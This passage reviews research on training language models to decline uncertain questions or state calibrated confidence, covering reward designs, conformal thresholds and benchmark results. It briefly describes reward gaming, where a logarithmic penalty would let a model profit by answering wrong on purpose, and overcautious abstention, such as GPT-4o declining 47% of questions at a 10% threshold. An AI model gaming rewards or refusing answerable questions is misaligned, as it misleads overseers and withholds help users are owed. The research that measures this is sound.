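Early training methods used labelled examples. In R-Tuning, a method from 2024, developers test a model on training questions, label those it can't answer as questions to decline, and fine-tune the model on the result. The stage of Llama 3's post-training described earlier works similarly. The labels describe the model before fine-tuning, so they can become outdated as the model changes. The model also has to generalise from the examples, and the experiments on associated errors showed that it may fail to do so when its wrong answers look like correct recall inside the model.

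Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. TruthRL (2026) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This matches the penalty formula given earlier with a threshold of 0.5. Raising the reward for abstaining to 0.5 should move the threshold to 0.75, and lowering it to −0.5 should move it to 0.25.

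Zhang and colleagues trained models with all three rewards and found that the answer rate hardly changed. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, it varied by less than five percentage points. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, answered 73%, 73% and 74% of the TriviaQA questions. The training reduced errors, but it seems to have taught the model a fixed level of caution instead of teaching it to adjust its caution to the reward.

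TruthRL could have lowered its error rate at a given answer rate either by answering more questions correctly or by choosing better which ones to decline. Of the questions it declined, the original model had answered about 84% incorrectly and the rest correctly. But a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy, set to give the same answer rate, chose which questions to decline just as well. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

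This suggested training the model only for accuracy and letting a separate program decide which answers to withhold, which is a simpler method. The table compares error rates among the answers given, averaged over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. Each row uses the answer rate of the method in its first column. UCPO is another reinforcement-learning method.

| Method of training to abstain | Its error rate | Original model with a semantic-entropy threshold | Accuracy-trained model with a probe threshold |
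|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

The simpler method clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but was only slightly better than TruthRL. Across all three TruthRL rewards, it won 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. Its main practical advantage is that developers can change the answer rate without retraining the model. But they have to train the probe on a set of graded answers after the accuracy training, which often weakened the model's own signals of confidence, especially in Llama.

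### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of rewarding abstention, developers can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, give an answer and then state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward was

*reward = c − (q − c)²*

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared part is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecast is. An answer that is right with probability *p* has an expected reward of

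*p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q²*

This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 0.3. Stating 0.3 gets an average reward of 0.09, while stating 0.9 gets −0.27. The usual reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, would average 0.3 whatever confidence the model stated.

An honest model's expected reward is *p*², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every scoring rule has this property. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, the same honest guess would earn about −0.31 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0. The model could then gain by deliberately answering wrong.

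The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant ones. The table compares the base model with versions trained on each reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence.

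| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training the model to state its confidence honestly barely reduced its accuracy. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was only 0.03, but a model that always claimed 62% confidence would score just as well without giving any useful information. The AUROC of 0.69 better measures whether the confidence can help someone decide which answers to trust. At that level, any cut-off that removes most of the wrong answers also removes many right ones. In the model trained only for right answers, the probabilities of the answer tokens separated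 right answers from wrong ones slightly better on HotpotQA (0.72), though they did worse on the other datasets (0.60).

On maths problems, the new reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Calibration improved further when the model was shown written examples of how to analyse its uncertainty before the reinforcement learning, but its accuracy on other kinds of question dropped significantly. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

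This kind of training doesn't teach a model to abstain. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and can earn at most 0, so a guess with honestly stated confidence is always at least as good. The user sees a guess with a low confidence score unless someone sets a cut-off below which the system withholds it.

### Guarantees from a threshold outside the model

A program that withholds uncertain answers needs a threshold. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can set the threshold so that the chance of answering is known in advance, using a sample of earlier questions called the calibration set. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the calibration questions by the uncertainty of the model's answers. If a new question comes from the same source, its uncertainty score is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking.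 With 99 calibration questions there are 100 possible places, so a threshold at the 70th-lowest score gives the model a 70% chance of answering.

This guarantees how often the model answers, but not how often it is right. For that, the researchers derive a second bound, which apart from a small correction is

*accuracy of given answers ≥ overall accuracy × share of right answers kept ÷ answer rate*

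If a model is right on 60% of all questions, and the threshold lets it answer 70% of them while keeping 90% of its right answers, at least 77% of the answers it gives should be right. This bound is less reliable than the first because the proof treats accuracy on the calibration set as the model's true accuracy, and a small sample can easily be off by several points. In tests on six datasets, the method's answers were right 75% of the time on average.

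Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set a limit on the error rate directly:

1. They list *K* possible thresholds before looking at the calibration results.
2. For each threshold, they count the *n* calibration answers that would pass it and calculate the share that are wrong.
3. They add a safety margin to allow for chance:

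   *upper bound = share wrong + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n)*

   where *δ* is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.
4. They choose the most permissive threshold whose upper bound is no higher than the target error rate. If there is none, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

Suppose the target error rate is 10%, with 20 possible thresholds and *δ* at 5%. If 1,000 answers pass a threshold, the margin is 5.5 percentage points, so the threshold is accepted only if at most 4.5% of those answers are wrong. If fewer than 300 answers pass, the threshold is rejected even if they are all right. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which is more exact, needs only 57 answers if none is wrong.

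In this example, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of either finding no threshold or finding one with a long-run error rate of 10% or less. The guarantee covers the average over all the answers given, so the error rate could be much higher for one group of questions, such as those about obscure people, if easier questions balance it out. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many right answers the system withholds.

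The guarantee requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions, and it no longer holds if the developer changes the model or how it samples answers. It also depends on correcting for trying many thresholds. The algorithm printed in the paper leaves out *K*, so anyone who copies it loses the guarantee the theorem proves.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested how well a threshold carries over to different questions, though without a formal guarantee. Moon used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, estimated each answer's chance of being right from P(True), adjusted to match graded answers, and withheld answers whose estimate fell below the threshold. The table shows averages for questions from the same source as the graded ones. The last column is approximate and derived from the paper's averages.

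| Required chance of being right | Questions answered | Right among these | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% | About 30% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% | About 70% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% | More than 90% |

A strict threshold on a weak signal makes a model decline most of the questions it could answer correctly. When Moon adjusted the estimates with TriviaQA questions and applied them to PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the results were worse. At a threshold of 0.75, the models answered 29% of the questions but made so many errors that, under the matching penalty for wrong answers, they would have scored better by declining everything. When Moon adjusted the estimates with PopQA questions and applied them to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious.

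### Do models follow a stated scoring rule?

It would be simpler to tell the model the penalty for an error and let it decide whether to answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose. To follow this rule, a model has to treat abstention as an allowed reply, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold the penalty sets. Moon tested these requirements separately.

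The prompt told the models to abstain if their chance of being right was below the threshold and stated how much credit an abstention would earn. In some prompts, Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate.

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
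| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

A model that followed the rule would abstain more often as the threshold rose. Without the extra line, these models abstained slightly less often as it rose, and with the line their abstention rate stayed about the same. One version of OLMo 3 7B made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining to answer at one threshold but answering at a stricter one. The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect than the threshold it specified.

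Poor estimates of their own accuracy don't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked whether to give it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), they averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate on ordinary questions by only about three percentage points.

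With the extra line, the models answered only 7–9% of the questions but got more than 80% of those right. At a threshold of 0.75, that was still enough to score about as well as the external program. A crude instruction can therefore make a model very cautious, but it doesn't let a user adjust the level of caution.

The leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more as the penalty rose, so a complete lack of response to the penalty may be limited to smaller models. Larger models can still deviate far from the stated rule. Moon cites a result from Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

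Moon also tried to train the behaviour into OLMo 3 7B, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5, but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it had not seen. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, both versions went back to answering about 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, up from 5% or less, so they had learned to abstain only in response to a particular prompt.

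The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher than it would have by always declining, at a threshold not used in its training. Moon also notes another study in which models, each trained for one fixed penalty, did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. Training can therefore make a model usefully cautious for a known error penalty, even if the model doesn't learn to adjust its caution to other penalties.

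### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning models have often been worse at abstaining, even though writing out its reasoning gives a model a chance to detect that it lacks an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 datasets. The questions had unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information, or depended on a subjective interpretation. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, and it did harm even in maths and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on.

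*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it isn't. Other researchers found the same gap between detection and behaviour in ordinary chat models. In the tests on factual questions described earlier, Zhao and colleagues also found that extra reasoning could turn abstentions into false answers.

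The usual reward for training reasoning models is a likely cause. It gives no credit for abstaining, so, like the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise, it favours guessing over saying "I don't know". Damani and colleagues' results support this explanation. Both of their trained models reasoned before answering, but when the reward was only for right answers, the model's stated confidence was useless for detecting its errors. The other reward made the stated confidence informative, so the reward seems to matter more than the reasoning.

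Reasoning can also help indirectly, by giving an external program better answers to choose from. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with a combination of accuracy training and a probe. On Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model they tested, the combination's error rate was 5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same answer rate. On the other two models, its average error rate was slightly higher.

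### How often leading models answer wrongly or decline

An error rate is hard to interpret without the abstention rate. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives both for 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult factual questions. Without web search or other tools, the model answered 60.1% of the questions correctly, was unsure on 12.9%, and got the remaining 27.0% wrong. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, answered 41% and 39.2% correctly.

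The table lists these results alongside the SimpleQA results given earlier for two OpenAI models. Its last column shows how often each model gave a wrong answer when it didn't give a right one.

| Model and benchmark | Right | Wrong | Declined or unsure | Wrong when not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 25% |
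| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97% |

The benchmarks differ, so we can't use the table to rank the models. It shows that one model can have much more knowledge than another and still guess more readily when it lacks the answer. All three models are older than GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026), so the figures don't describe the newest models.

The average hallucination rate fell across an earlier series of OpenAI models, from 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These figures come from *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that quotes press coverage of OpenAI's documentation. The post gives no abstention rates, so the later models may have answered more accurately, declined to answer more often, or both. The rates can't be compared with the SimpleQA results because SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be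 difficult.

Stated confidence has become more accurate in at least one recent model, but this doesn't always lead to caution. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-5 was right 82–84% of the time and stated confidence slightly below its accuracy, while the other four models were less well calibrated. Warnings in the prompt that clinical details might be missing hardly affected any model's accuracy. When they replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", the models differed widely in how often they chose the new option, and some kept picking wrong options with high confidence.

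Without search tools, a model's error rate on factual questions depends on what it has learned and whether it declines to answer the rest. Search lets it look up facts it never learned, such as a birthplace or a paper's title, so the error rate also depends on whether it searches, finds a reliable page and reads it correctly. The blog post on GPT-5.2 reports that web browsing lowered the model's hallucination rate further. Searching can also correct confident errors about familiar subjects, which methods based on the model's own uncertainty tend to miss, but only if the model searches even when it already seems to have an answer.

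A search may also return pages that don't contain the answer, much like the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, and the model then has to recognise that the answer is missing.
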